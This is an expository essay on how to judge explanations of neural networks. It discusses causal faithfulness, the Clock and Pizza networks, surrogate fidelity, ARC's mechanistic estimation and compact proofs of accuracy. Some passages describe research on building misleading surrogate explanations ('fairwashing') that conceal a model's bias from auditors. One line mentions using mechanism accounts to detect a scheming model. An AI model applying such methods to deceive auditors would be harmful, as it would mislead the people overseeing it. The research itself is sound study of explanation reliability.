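These deductions lack information about causes. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, use a definition that supplies it: *X* is a direct cause of *Y* if some possible intervention on *X* would change *Y* while everything else stays fixed. The relation runs in one direction. Lengthening the pole lengthens the shadow, but shining a lamp on the shadow doesn't change the pole.

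A defender of premise 4 can answer that predictions about interventions are predictions too. Anyone who thinks the barometer explains the storm should predict that jamming its needle will keep the weather fine, and that prediction fails. This answer works for both examples, but it changes the standard. If an explanation has to predict what happens when researchers intervene on the parts it names, it is being tested for causal faithfulness, even if the researchers read the result off the outputs.

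In 2011, David Kaplan and Carl Craver turned the demand for causes into a rule for models in neuroscience. Under their rule, a model explains a phenomenon only if its variables correspond to parts, activities or features of the mechanism that produces the phenomenon, and the dependencies among those variables correspond to causal relations among the parts. One of their examples is an equation for finger movements. People who wag their index fingers in parallel, like windscreen wipers, and gradually speed up will suddenly switch to moving them in mirror image. The equation predicts the switch well, but its variables don't stand for anything in the brain or the muscles. Kaplan and Craver conclude that it describes the phenomenon but doesn't explain it.

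They allow idealised models and don't require every detail, so their rule is compatible with partial accounts like the circuit for repeated text, whose attention heads are real parts of the network. Under the rule, an account of the XOR network would fail if its P and Q corresponded to nothing in the neurons, however well it predicted the network's outputs.

### The lookup table and the restated task

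Premise 4 excludes a lookup table of a network's outputs by requiring that the explanations compared be equally simple. For example, a network might add two numbers from 0 to 58 and give the remainder after division by 59. It has 3,481 possible inputs (59 × 59), and a table of its answers takes about 20,500 bits. Any explanation that states a rule is far shorter than the table.

But simplicity then favours the wrong account. The shortest way to predict every answer is to say that the network computes (*a* + *b*) mod 59. This statement matches the network on all 3,481 inputs and is simpler than any description of how the network does the sum, so by premise 4 it should beat every mechanistic explanation, although it only restates the task. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for describing an information-processing system: what it computes, what algorithm and representations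 it uses, and how its physical parts carry out the algorithm. A standard based only on outputs and simplicity will tend to pick a description at the first level, even when someone has asked about the second.

Millière and Buckner describe the same mistake at the other extreme. A language model written out in full as one mathematical function would imply the outputs without explaining them, as would the complete record of a computation. They use the term "re-description fallacy" for treating phrases like "next-token prediction" or "matrix multiplication" as if they settled questions about how a model is organised inside.

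### The Clock and the Pizza

Modular addition is also the best-known case where two networks give the same answers but seem to compute them differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add modulo 59, one standard and one with its attention fixed to treat all positions alike. Both learned to represent numbers as points on a circle, and both reached perfect accuracy.

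An ordinary clock face, with 12 numbers spaced 30 degrees apart, can illustrate both algorithms. To add 8 and 6, the Clock algorithm adds their angles, 240° and 180°, to get 420°, which is one full turn plus 60°, the position of 2. Adding angles this way requires multiplying the coordinates of the two points, which attention can do. The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two points, which lies inside the circle in the direction of 210°, and doubles that direction to get the same 420°. It needs only absolute values, which the other layers compute easily. On a single circle, it fails for opposite numbers such as 1 and 7, because their midpoint is the centre of the circle and has no direction. The network compensates by using several circles with different spacings, so that numbers that are opposite on one circle are closer together on another.

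For each candidate answer *c*, the two algorithms compute these scores, where *w* is the angle between neighbouring numbers:

Clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| · cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Both scores are highest when *c* is the right answer, so the algorithms can't be distinguished by accuracy. They can be distinguished by the scores themselves, because the extra factor in the Pizza formula shrinks all of its scores when *a* and *b* are far apart on the circle. When Zhong and colleagues kept a single circle in the network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the network's scores and the Clock formula about 75%. The example therefore counts against accuracy more than against output fidelity in general, since a stricter measure that compares all the scores favours the right account here.

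*The Clock and the Pizza* also measures how a small change in each input number's representation affects the network's output scores. The two effects should match in the Pizza algorithm, which treats both numbers the same way, but generally should not in the Clock algorithm. The similarity between the effects was 99% in the network with fixed attention and 33% in the standard one.

Two papers from 2025 dispute that these are different algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) treats them as two versions of one procedure, modelled on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. By that theorem, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, each group of neurons picks out a set of neighbouring numbers on its own circle, and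 the answer is the number that all the sets share. The paper compares the Clock and the Pizza to two programs that search a graph in the same order but store their lists differently.

An overlapping team, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, went further in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (2025). They downloaded Zhong's original networks and studied all the neurons that use the same circle together. If the standard network adds angles, the values that reach these neurons should form a ring. In both networks they formed a filled disc, as expected under the Pizza algorithm, and two dimensions captured more than 99% of their variation. The neurons in both networks were also most active when *a* and *b* were close together, which Zhong and colleagues had taken as the mark of the Pizza. The team concludes that the Clock is possible in theory but does not occur naturally.

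This doesn't help premise 4. If they are right, the Clock account of the standard network implies the correct answer for all 3,481 inputs but is wrong about the mechanism. Researchers had believed that account for years, and ablation experiments had supported it. If McCracken's description is the better one, whether two networks use "the same algorithm" depends on how much detail one asks for, and equal predictions don't settle how much that should be. Under either paper, the measured differences between the two networks remain, and they affect what happens when someone edits the networks.

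### Surrogate models and the inputs they leave out

Researchers in explainable AI, an older field that mostly treats models as black boxes, have judged explanations by prediction since the 1990s. Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik (1996) put questions to a trained network and built a decision tree that imitated its answers. They scored the tree by its fidelity, which is the share of inputs on which the surrogate *c* agrees with the black box *b*:

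fidelity(*c*) = (number of inputs *x* with *c*(*x*) = *b*(*x*)) / (number of inputs)

The definition became standard. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) defines fidelity as how accurately an interpretable model imitates a black box. The survey measures fidelity like ordinary accuracy, but compares the interpretable model's answers with the black box's answers instead of the true ones.

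LIME, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016, applies the idea to one decision at a time. It makes many altered copies of an input, for instance by deleting words from a text, and records what the model does with each. It then fits a simple linear model *g* to those results and gives more weight to copies that are close to the original input *x*. The chosen *g* minimises

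L(*f*, *g*, π_*x*) + Ω(*g*)

where L is the mismatch with the model *f*, weighted by the closeness π_*x*, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. This is premise 4 in the form of an algorithm, since it looks for good predictions and simplicity and for nothing else.

Rudin argues that such explanations "must be wrong" because a perfect one would be the original model. This is too strong if taken literally, since both explanations of the XOR network match all its outputs and neither is the network. But a surrogate that does not match every output misdescribes the model somewhere, and one that does may still rely on different inputs from the model, as Rudin argued about COMPAS. Rudin therefore proposes calling surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations, and recommends using models simple enough to need no surrogate when the stakes are high.

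Other researchers have since built misleading surrogates on purpose. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, imagined a company that wants to defend an unfair model against people who have complained about its decisions. They measured unfairness as the gap between two groups in the share of people who get the favourable prediction. Their program searched for short lists of if-then rules that minimise

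(1 − β) · error + β · unfairness + λ*K*

where the error is the rate of disagreement with the black box, *K* is the number of rules, and β and λ set the weights. They then kept the surrogates with at most half the black box's unfairness and chose the one with the highest fidelity.

On census data, the black box predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and its predictions had a gap of 0.13 between men and women. The chosen surrogate agreed with the black box 90.8% of the time and had a gap of 0.058. An auditing tool that ranks inputs by their influence placed sex second for the black box and last for the surrogate. On data about reoffending, the surrogate reduced the gap between racial groups from 0.17 to 0.08, but it agreed with the black box only 74.8% of the time.

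Explaining one decision at a time made the deception easier, because fidelity then only requires the surrogate to match the black box's decision about one person. Aïvodji and colleagues looked at 2,634 women whom the black box had rejected and for whom the gap among similar people was above 0.05. When they put enough weight on fairness, they found a surrogate for each woman that matched the decision about her and showed no gap among people like her.

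These surrogates succeed because their predictions don't fully match the black box's. The gap depends only on the predictions and on who belongs to which group, so a surrogate with perfect fidelity would have the same gap as the black box. A disagreement rate of 9.2% is more than enough to shrink the gap, since changing the decision for about 7% of one sex reduces it from 0.13 to 0.058. An auditor who could query the black box could also measure the gap directly. The experiment undermines the habit of treating 90% fidelity as good enough.

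In a follow-up paper, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) found that such deceptive surrogates also rationalise later decisions about people they were not built to convince, and that they transfer from one black box to another. Aïvodji and colleagues propose working out how widely unfairness varies among all high-fidelity surrogates. If the range is wide, an auditor can infer very little about fairness from fidelity.

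Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, showed that a surrogate can mislead even with perfect fidelity. In their proof, a black box has two numerical inputs, one permitted and one forbidden, which are always equal in the data. The black box outputs yes when the forbidden input is zero or more, and the surrogate applies the same rule to the permitted input. They agree on every case that can occur in the data, but the surrogate does not include the input on which the black box depends. A second theorem covers less extreme cases. Roughly, if simple rules can reconstruct the effect of the forbidden inputs from the others, a misleading surrogate with high fidelity exists.

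Lakkaraju and Bastani tested the idea on records of about 32,000 defendants released on bail in the United States. They asked 47 law students which of 37 pieces of information a model should and shouldn't use. The students most wanted the model to leave out race and gender and to use earlier jail terms and earlier failures to appear in court. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that did the reverse, and three surrogates for it. In the main study, 41 of the students each saw either the model or one surrogate, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

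| What the student saw | Uses race and gender | Uses jail terms and missed court dates | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | yes | no | 100% | 9.1% |
| Surrogate 1 | no | no | 97.3% | 70% |
| Surrogate 2 | yes | yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Surrogate 3 | no | yes | 98.2% | 88% |

With only about ten students in each group, the exact percentages mean little, but the difference between 10% and 88% is unlikely to be due to chance. The students had also read a warning that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. The surrogate that mentions race and gender does have the highest fidelity, but it leads Surrogate 3 by only 0.7 percentage points, or about 56 of the 8,000 defendants in the test data, which no user would notice.

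One could show that Surrogate 3 is wrong without examining the model's internals, by changing only the recorded race of a defendant. The model's decision would sometimes change, but the surrogate implies that it never would. The surrogate had high fidelity only for the kinds of defendants in the data, among whom race is correlated with other facts.

### Matching the steps and having other virtues

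Ayonrinde and Jaburi reject premise 4 and replace it with two further demands. An explanation has to match the network's activations layer by layer, which they call explanatory faithfulness, and it should have certain virtues taken from philosophy of science. The first demand assumes that there is something definite to match, which they call the "ur-explanation". This is an idealised account of the network's behaviour in terms of the structure it has learned. They accept that it may be dull, for example when a network has memorised its answers or relies on faulty rules of thumb.

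In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish conditions that make an explanation valid from virtues that make it good. To be valid, an explanation must be about the network itself, refer to real entities inside it, give a step-by-step causal chain and make predictions that could turn out false. Surrogates usually fail to provide the causal chain. Ayonrinde and Jaburi then compare valid explanations by their virtues, and consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important.

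Fruitfulness is the probability an explanation gives to data that nobody had when they devised it. This disposes of a lookup table that lists only the inputs researchers have tested, because it predicts nothing about the rest. An explanation *E* is hard to vary if no small change to it would increase

log P(data | *E*) − *k*(*E*)

where *k* measures complexity. An account that people can patch whenever it fails scores poorly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suspect sparse autoencoders of this fault, because researchers can keep enlarging the dictionary or activating more latents, and some latents hardly affect what the model does.

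They also value co-explanation, the ability to account for several observations together. They define it as the log probability an explanation gives to all the data jointly, minus the sum of the log probabilities it gives to each observation alone. An explanation that predicts every output with certainty gives probability 1 to each observation and to all of them together, so its co-explanation is zero, whether it is an algorithm or a complete lookup table. The two have to be distinguished by their simplicity, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider it an open question how to measure that.

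The Clock account has the virtues of being simple, elegant and easy to test, but the shape of the activations inside the network counts against it. Of the two demands, matching the steps therefore does more to correct premise 4. The virtues mainly help to choose among accounts that match the steps about equally well.

### Mechanisms with the same outputs on every input

Someone who cares only about what a network does may reply that two mechanisms don't differ in any way that matters if they give the same output on every possible input. This is plainly right for some differences. For example, shuffling the neurons within a layer, along with their connections, changes only the description of the network, and nobody wants an explanation to depend on the order of the neurons.

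Researchers can check the condition "every possible input" only when there are few inputs, such as the four for the XOR network or the 3,481 pairs in modular addition. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁷ possible inputs of just ten tokens. Any fidelity measured for such a model therefore comes from a sample, and accounts that agree on the sample can disagree elsewhere, as the bail model and its surrogate would if someone changed only a defendant's race. Gao gives this as a main reason for studying mechanisms. When it is hard to tell from a model's behaviour whether it is scheming, researchers may be able to use an account of its mechanism to distinguish between hypotheses that fit the behaviour equally well.

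The reply also assumes that the network stays as it is, but developers edit, compress and further train networks. Two mechanisms that agree on every input can give different outputs after the same change. Zhong and colleagues found this in their two networks, which gave the same answer to every sum. When they kept only the three most important circles in the representation of the numbers, the standard network still got every sum right, but the accuracy of the network with fixed attention fell to 91.4%. With a single circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8% overall and to zero for pairs of numbers at certain distances from each other, as the Pizza account predicts. The standard network also made mistakes with a single circle, but they did not depend on that distance.

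## Predicting a network's performance from its weights

Under a much stricter version of the prediction standard, someone who has the explanation and the network's weights must be able to deduce how well the network performs on average, rather than estimate it from a sample of its outputs.

A surrogate model cannot pass this test, because researchers have to run the network to learn how well the surrogate matches it. A lookup table fails too, because someone has to run the network to fill in each entry. Restating the task, as in "the network adds modulo 59", also fails, because someone must already know that the statement is true to infer perfect accuracy from it.

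The test still scores a prediction about outputs, but the prediction has to be deduced from the network's weights, and that deduction will usually fail if the explanation gets the mechanism wrong. If a network uses the Pizza algorithm, the Clock explanation can't be used to deduce its accuracy from its weights, because the weights don't carry out the multiplications that the Clock requires.

### What counts as deduction

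The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (January 2026) defends this standard in its strongest form. ARC holds that if training has optimised a network for some loss, an explanation of the network amounts to a "mechanistic estimate" of that loss. In its examples, ARC estimates accuracy, which is closely related. A mechanistic estimate is deduced from the network's structure, whereas sampling generalises from individual examples.

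*Competing with sampling*, published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in November 2025, illustrates the difference between sampling and mechanistic estimation. Suppose a network takes *n* bits and outputs 0 or 1, and a simple argument from its weights gives an estimated average output of 0. The network is then run on 100 inputs and outputs 1 every time. A sampler would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator should answer 100/2ⁿ, which is about 0.0001 for 20 bits. It can count the 100 outputs that were checked, but it can't assume the others are similar, because it has found nothing in the network's structure that connects them. If the network really does always output 1, ARC expects that a short explanation of this exists, but the estimate must not change until someone supplies it.

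Mechanistic estimates can be very crude. For example, one could estimate the accuracy of a network choosing among ten answers as 10% before any analysis. ARC therefore scores estimates in two ways.

The first score is the squared error for a given amount of compute, with sampling as the baseline. If the true accuracy is *p*, sampling with *N* runs has an expected squared error of

*p*(1 − *p*) / *N*

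If a network is 95.3% accurate, estimating its accuracy from 10,000 randomly sampled inputs gives a typical error of about 0.2 percentage points. A mechanistic estimate is competitive with sampling if its error is no larger for the same number of operations. A single estimate could be close by luck, so ARC averages the squared error over many versions of the network, made by adding noise to the weights or retraining from different random seeds.

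The second score is surprise accounting, the sum in bits that ARC also applied to its circuit of logic gates. For a trained network, ARC speaks of "full understanding" when the total surprise is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting the weights. Picking the best of 1,024 random networks, for example, takes 10 bits.

### A ten-parameter network explained in full

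The smallest network in ARC's case study reads two numbers, *x*₀ and then *x*₁, and has to give the position of the second-largest, which with two numbers is the smaller one. It is a recurrent network, meaning that it reads its input one item at a time and updates a list of hidden values, here two of them:

*h*₁ = ReLU(*W*_in *x*₀),  *h*₂ = ReLU(*W*_hid *h*₁ + *W*_in *x*₁),  scores = *W*_out *h*₂

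ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The three tables hold 2, 4 and 4 weights. The network's answer is the position with the higher score.

The method is easiest to see in an idealised version that ARC built by hand. Every weight in this version is +1 or −1, and it gives the right answer on every input. Its first neuron ends with the value ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₀) and its second with ReLU(*x*₀ − *x*₁). The score for position 0 is the first value minus the second, and the score for position 1 is the reverse. Given 3 and then 5, the neurons end with 2 and 0, so the scores are 2 and −2, and the network correctly picks position 0.

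The trained weights follow the same pattern of signs but not the same sizes, and the trained network makes a mistake about once in 13,000 inputs. ARC deduces that rate as follows:

1. Rescale the hidden neurons so that the input weights become +1 and −1. The result is an exactly equivalent network.
2. Check the signs of all ten weights, and check whether each of the four hidden weights is larger or smaller than 1 in size. These facts imply that the score for position 1 minus the score for position 0 equals *a*₀*x*₀ − *a*₁*x*₁, with both coefficients positive. The coefficients differ between six wedge-shaped regions of the plane of possible inputs.
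3. In four of the regions, check which coefficient is larger. This is enough to show that the network is right everywhere in them.
4. The other two regions contain the line *x*₀ = *x*₁, where the right answer switches. There the network is always right only if the coefficients are equal, and they are equal to within about one part in 2¹¹, or 2,048.

The error rate follows by geometry. The network switches its answer along a line whose slope differs from 1 by 1/2,048, so it lies at an angle of about 1/4,096 radians to the correct line. Mistakes occur only between the two lines, in two thin wedges with a total angle of 1/2,048. Because the inputs come from a normal distribution that is the same in every direction, the error rate is that angle divided by a full turn:

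1 / (2π × 2,048) ≈ 1 / 13,000

This is very close to the measured rate. The deduction takes a few operations, while sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be as accurate.

The surprise is also easy to add up. A yes-or-no check adds one bit, and finding that two numbers are equal to within one part in 2¹¹ adds 11 bits.

| Step | Surprise in bits |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the neurons | 0 |
| Signs of ten weights and sizes of four | 14 |
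| Deducing the form of the score difference | 0 |
| Comparing the coefficients in four regions | 4 |
| Near-equality of the coefficients in two regions | 22 |
| Surprise left once one has the explanation | about 0 |
| Total | about 40 |

ARC considers this a full understanding because 40 bits "plausibly" matches the optimisation that training had to do, which included making those coefficients nearly equal. ARC gives no separate estimate of that optimisation, so the match is a judgement, and the threshold for full understanding is less exact than the 40-bit figure.

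### Networks with 32 and 432 parameters

Checking regions one by one stops working in deeper networks, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. The checks would soon take up more bits than the weights and require more compute than sampling.

ARC's next network has four hidden neurons and 32 parameters, takes three numbers as input, and is right 98.5% of the time. The researchers avoided many checks by using approximate symmetries among the weights. They produced two estimates of the network's accuracy, using different amounts of computation, and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. They think they "more-or-less" fully understand the network, and their analysis let them build a better one by hand, with 99.99% accuracy.

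The third network reads ten numbers, has 16 hidden neurons and 432 parameters, and is right 95.3% of the time. The researchers looked for features, as most interpretability researchers would, and found some clear ones. One neuron holds approximately the largest number before the latest one. Another holds how much the latest number raised that maximum. After the sequence 1, 4, 2, 7, the two neurons hold about 4 and 3. Three more neurons use these values to compute maxima, and two of the three each leave out one recent number. These "leave-one-out" maxima help with the task because if leaving out a number lowers the maximum, that number was the largest, and the lower maximum is the second-largest.

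From this idea ARC built a network by hand, with 22 hidden neurons, that computes all ten leave-one-out maxima and reaches 99% accuracy. The trained network is right 95.3% of the time, so the two must agree on at least 94.3% of inputs, a higher rate than some published surrogates reach. ARC says its explanation of the trained network is still incomplete, although many researchers would have presented the handmade network as an explanation. Most of the other 11 neurons in the trained network have dense connections that nobody has untangled, most of its neurons correspond to nothing in the handmade one, and the small errors in each approximation grow as the analysis moves to more complex neurons. The handmade network shows a good way to do the task, but nobody can deduce the trained network's accuracy from it.

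ARC therefore posed a public challenge to estimate this network's accuracy mechanistically, as efficiently as sampling does. ARC would consider success a major research breakthrough. In June 2026, *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (Hilton, Christiano and Wu, 2026) still described good estimates for trained networks as hard "even for tiny models", and nobody appears to have published a solution since. Some readers have worked out more of what the neurons do, but they relied on correlations observed while running the network, and the challenge requires deducing those correlations from the weights.

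### The matching sampling principle

ARC believes that such estimates are always possible. Its matching sampling principle, which is a conjecture, holds that every kind of network has a mechanistic estimation procedure that does at least as well as sampling, provided the procedure gets a suitable explanation of the particular network. If the sampler may run the network 1/ε² times, then the procedure must take no more time than those runs, up to a constant factor, and must satisfy

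squared error ≤ ε² × (variance of the network's output)

which is what sampling achieves. The explanation may be about as long as the list of weights, but not much longer.

As stated, this has a loophole, because the explanation could contain the average itself. ARC closes it by splitting the input into a context *c* and a remainder *x*, and requiring the procedure to estimate the average over *x* for a randomly chosen *c*. There are too many possible values of *c* for a short explanation to list the average for each.

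The argument for the principle starts with a discrepancy that sampling can detect. Suppose we expect from a simple argument that a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 half the time, but we sample it and find a rate of 49%, too far off to be chance. Then something in the circuit must account for the difference. Perhaps only the first ten bits matter, and the circuit happens to output 1 in 49% of the 1,024 possible cases. The explanation then needs to include only the fact that the other 90 bits are irrelevant. There is no further reason for the gap of one percentage point, but the procedure can find it by checking all 1,024 cases.

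ARC hopes that a method which never does worse than sampling will do far better wherever a network has a lot of structure. *Competing with sampling* describes a hypothetical detector that raises an alarm only when three conditions hold at once, each of which holds for one input in a million. If the structure shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of an alarm is (10⁻⁶)³ = 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring the three conditions separately takes about three million samples, while waiting for an alarm would take about 10¹⁸. The estimate depends on the conditions being independent, and showing that they are would be the hard part in a trained network.

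The principle also relies on the word "mechanistic", which nobody has defined formally. ARC researchers spent about six months on a stronger conjecture, that some mechanistic procedure always beats sampling by at least a small margin. This might have let them replace "mechanistic" with a purely formal property, because they could search for any procedure that beats sampling by that margin. In December 2026, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues reported in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that an internal OpenAI model had found a counterexample, which they verified in the proof checker Lean. It refutes a version of the conjecture that counts queries, and makes the main version, about computing time, very likely false. They also note that quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads its samples evenly, often beats random sampling by such a margin without being mechanistic. Hilton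 and colleagues regard this as only a small setback for the matching sampling principle. But for now, deciding whether an estimate is a deduction still partly requires judgement, which is a problem for a standard whose appeal is that researchers can check it.

### Random networks and the bet on trained ones

ARC's best result so far is for untrained networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate such a network's average output over normally distributed inputs without running the network. They describe the distribution of activations at each layer by its cumulants, which are summary statistics. The first two orders are the means and covariances, and the higher orders measure how far the distribution departs from a normal one. They calculate each layer's cumulants from those of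 the previous layer, and the mean at the last layer is the estimate.

For a network with *n* neurons per layer and a fixed number of layers, sampling needs time proportional to *n*²/ε² to reach an error of ε. Wu and colleagues prove that their best procedure needs time proportional to only *n*/ε² when ε is small enough, so it is faster by a factor of *n*. The proof covers polynomial nonlinearities, but most of the experiments used ReLU. At a width of 256, the procedure beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the version that tracked the most cumulants did worse than sampling. These figures count arithmetic operations, and the method often takes longer to run than sampling because nobody has optimised the code.

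The cumulant method's advantage over sampling was largest for rare events. With enough compute for 5,695 samples, sampling does worse than guessing zero once the probability falls below about 1 in 5,700. The cumulant method still had a relative error under 30% for probabilities a hundred times smaller.

These results show that deduction can beat sampling, but they hardly test whether explanations make that possible. The random network has no learned structure, so the procedure from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) uses no explanation of it. The same is true of the problems in *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026), such as counting the solutions of random logical formulas. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* draws a comparison with a proof by induction, in which random networks are part of the base case and the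 inductive step would update an explanation alongside the weights at each step of training. The current method keeps only the low-order departures from a normal distribution, but in a trained network particular high-order departures can matter much more.

Work on even the base case, random networks, is unfinished. In June 2026 ARC opened a contest, with at least $100,000 in prizes, for better estimates on random networks with eight hidden layers. One entrant, who blogs as jamesrahenry, reported that careful sampling was still the best method in the first phase. This is only one entrant's account, but it is consistent with ARC's own results at that depth.

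Finished weights may not always be enough to predict a network's performance. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026), a personal account by one of its researchers, says most cryptographers believe in a form of obfuscation so strong that nobody could efficiently learn more from a program's code than from its inputs and outputs. If someone obfuscated a network's weights this way, analysing them would be hopeless. ARC proposes to watch the training and record structure as it forms, so that it could deduce performance from the weights and their history. But the account concedes that ARC doesn't yet have "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand", and describes continued failure on simple examples as a serious warning sign.

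In *Returning to ARC* (August 2026), Paul Christiano, who came back to lead ARC that year, observes that anyone can generate simple mathematics problems and find that GPT-5.6 solves most of them, but nobody can derive that success rate from how the model works. In physics and mathematics, by contrast, people have eventually explained nearly every surprising result of a computation. Christiano's first bet is that neural networks are no different in kind, so good explanations of their behaviour exist, which he thinks is very likely. His second is that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour was, so a training process could search for both. He puts this at "less than 50-50". He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers redundant, and sees a significant probability that, if the approach fails, ARC will know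 within 6 to 12 months.

A standard can be right even if nobody can meet it yet. But if the second bet fails, researchers will have no explanations of large networks that can be judged by this standard, and will have to use other grounds to choose among the explanations they do have.

### Proofs of a network's accuracy

Some researchers try to guarantee a network's performance instead of estimating it. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) use an explanation of a trained network to prove that its accuracy is at least some number *b*. The proof consists of a program that calculates *b* from the weights, a record of running it, and a mathematical argument that its result never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. A false explanation can therefore lead to a weak guarantee, but not a false one.

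They score a proof by its length, measured in arithmetic operations, and by its tightness, which is the guaranteed accuracy *b* divided by the true accuracy. Two extreme proofs require no explanation of the network. One guarantees an accuracy of at least 0% and requires no computation. The other runs the network on every possible input, which gives the exact accuracy but makes the proof extremely long. A good explanation should allow a short proof of a tight bound.

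Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, and the networks were right on 99.92% of them on average. The researchers found that the single attention head attends mostly to the largest number and copies it to the output. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. They wrote 102 proof strategies that use more or less of this account, including these:

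| What the proof uses | Operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (runs every input) | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| The network's three separate paths, checked on inputs with at most three distinct numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| The attention pattern as well, with the worst case assumed for much smaller numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding up the errors | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

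The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. It works because, if a network this simple is right on certain inputs with few distinct numbers, it is also right on mixtures of those inputs.

The shorter proofs give weaker guarantees because their account of the attention pattern is not quite true. Some of them treat attention as depending only on the size of each number, which ignores small irregularities in the weights. This simplification is more accurate for some of the 151 networks than for others, and where it was more accurate, proofs of the same kind and length gave tighter bounds. In the clearest case, the accuracy of the simplification accounted for 41% of the variation in tightness. So among equally short proofs, better predictions tended to go with a more faithful account of the mechanism.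 The evidence is a correlation on one toy task, but no comparable result supports ordinary output fidelity.

A proof must also assume the worst about whatever the explanation leaves out. Gross and colleagues separately simplified three of the matrices that determine the attention pattern, and each simplification introduced only a small error. Because they didn't know how the errors combine, they had to assume the most harmful combination. The resulting limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't build up across layers, and they suggest replacing proofs with estimates of the typical case, as ARC does.

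### Rival explanations of group multiplication

Compact proofs have helped settle a dispute between two published explanations of networks that learned to multiply the elements of a group. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two elements into a third. In the main example, the elements are the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, and multiplying two elements means doing one rearrangement after the other. The networks have one hidden layer and learn all 14,400 products.

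Chughtai and colleagues (2023) argued that the network represents each rearrangement as a matrix and multiplies the matrices. Stander and colleagues (2024) studied the same task and argued that the neurons sort rearrangements into classes called cosets, such as all those that move the second object to fourth place. On their account, a neuron is inactive when the product belongs to its class, and otherwise raises the scores of answers outside that class. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) use the case to show how hard it is to rely on such research, since both papers passed peer review but reached conflicting conclusions.

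Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both papers had described real properties of single neurons but not how the neurons work together. In their account, the matrices shuffle a small set of vectors. For rearrangements of five objects, the simplest such set has five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, and the network needs a neuron for each of the 25 ordered pairs of vectors. Together these neurons give the highest score to the correct product. The account also explains why networks learn one type of four-dimensional matrix much more often than another, which had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. The rarer type needs at least ten vectors, and so at least 100 neurons.

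To turn an explanation into a proof, Wu and colleagues first construct an idealised network that follows it exactly. They calculate the margin by which the idealised network prefers the right answer, and then a limit on how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones. If the margin is larger than that limit, the real network must also be right. They tried this on 100 trained networks:

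| Explanation used | Mean guaranteed accuracy | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| None (runs every input) | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Cosets | 0% | not reported |
| Shuffled vectors | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |

The matrix account gave no useful guarantee either, because it leaves the way the network multiplies the matrices as a black box.

The 50.4% is an average of two very different groups. For 45 of the 100 networks the guarantee was at least 95%, and for most of the others it was zero. Wu and colleagues examined the failures and found that a different 45 networks did not fit their account, for example because neurons for some of the pairs were missing. The mean guarantee for the remaining 55 was 91.7%. All 100 networks had both of the single-neuron properties that the earlier papers described, so checking for those properties would not have revealed the problem.

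A guarantee of zero is weaker evidence against an explanation than it looks. Someone has to translate the informal explanation into a proof, and Wu and colleagues say their translation of the coset account may have been needlessly pessimistic. They were also testing a rival to their own account. A high guarantee does not have this weakness, since no translation could produce one for a network that performs badly. Stander and colleagues had supported the coset account with causal interventions, but when Wu and colleagues repeated these on a network that the account cannot fit, the results still appeared to support it. In this case, a tight proof was better evidence for an explanation than a successful intervention. It was also much harder to get, and the best account still covers only about half of the networks.

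### Explanations that nobody can read, and single cases

ARC accepts that an explanation could pass these tests without helping anyone understand the network. In *Competing with sampling*, it expects the explanation of a real network to be written in some formal language, possibly as long as the network and just as incomprehensible. An algorithm would use the explanation to compute an estimate. *AlgZoo* describes the approach as ambitious and mechanistic "but perhaps not as 'interpretability'". Such an explanation can still serve someone who wants to know how often a network will fail, but someone who wants to learn from the network or argue with its reasons needs more than a good score on these tests.

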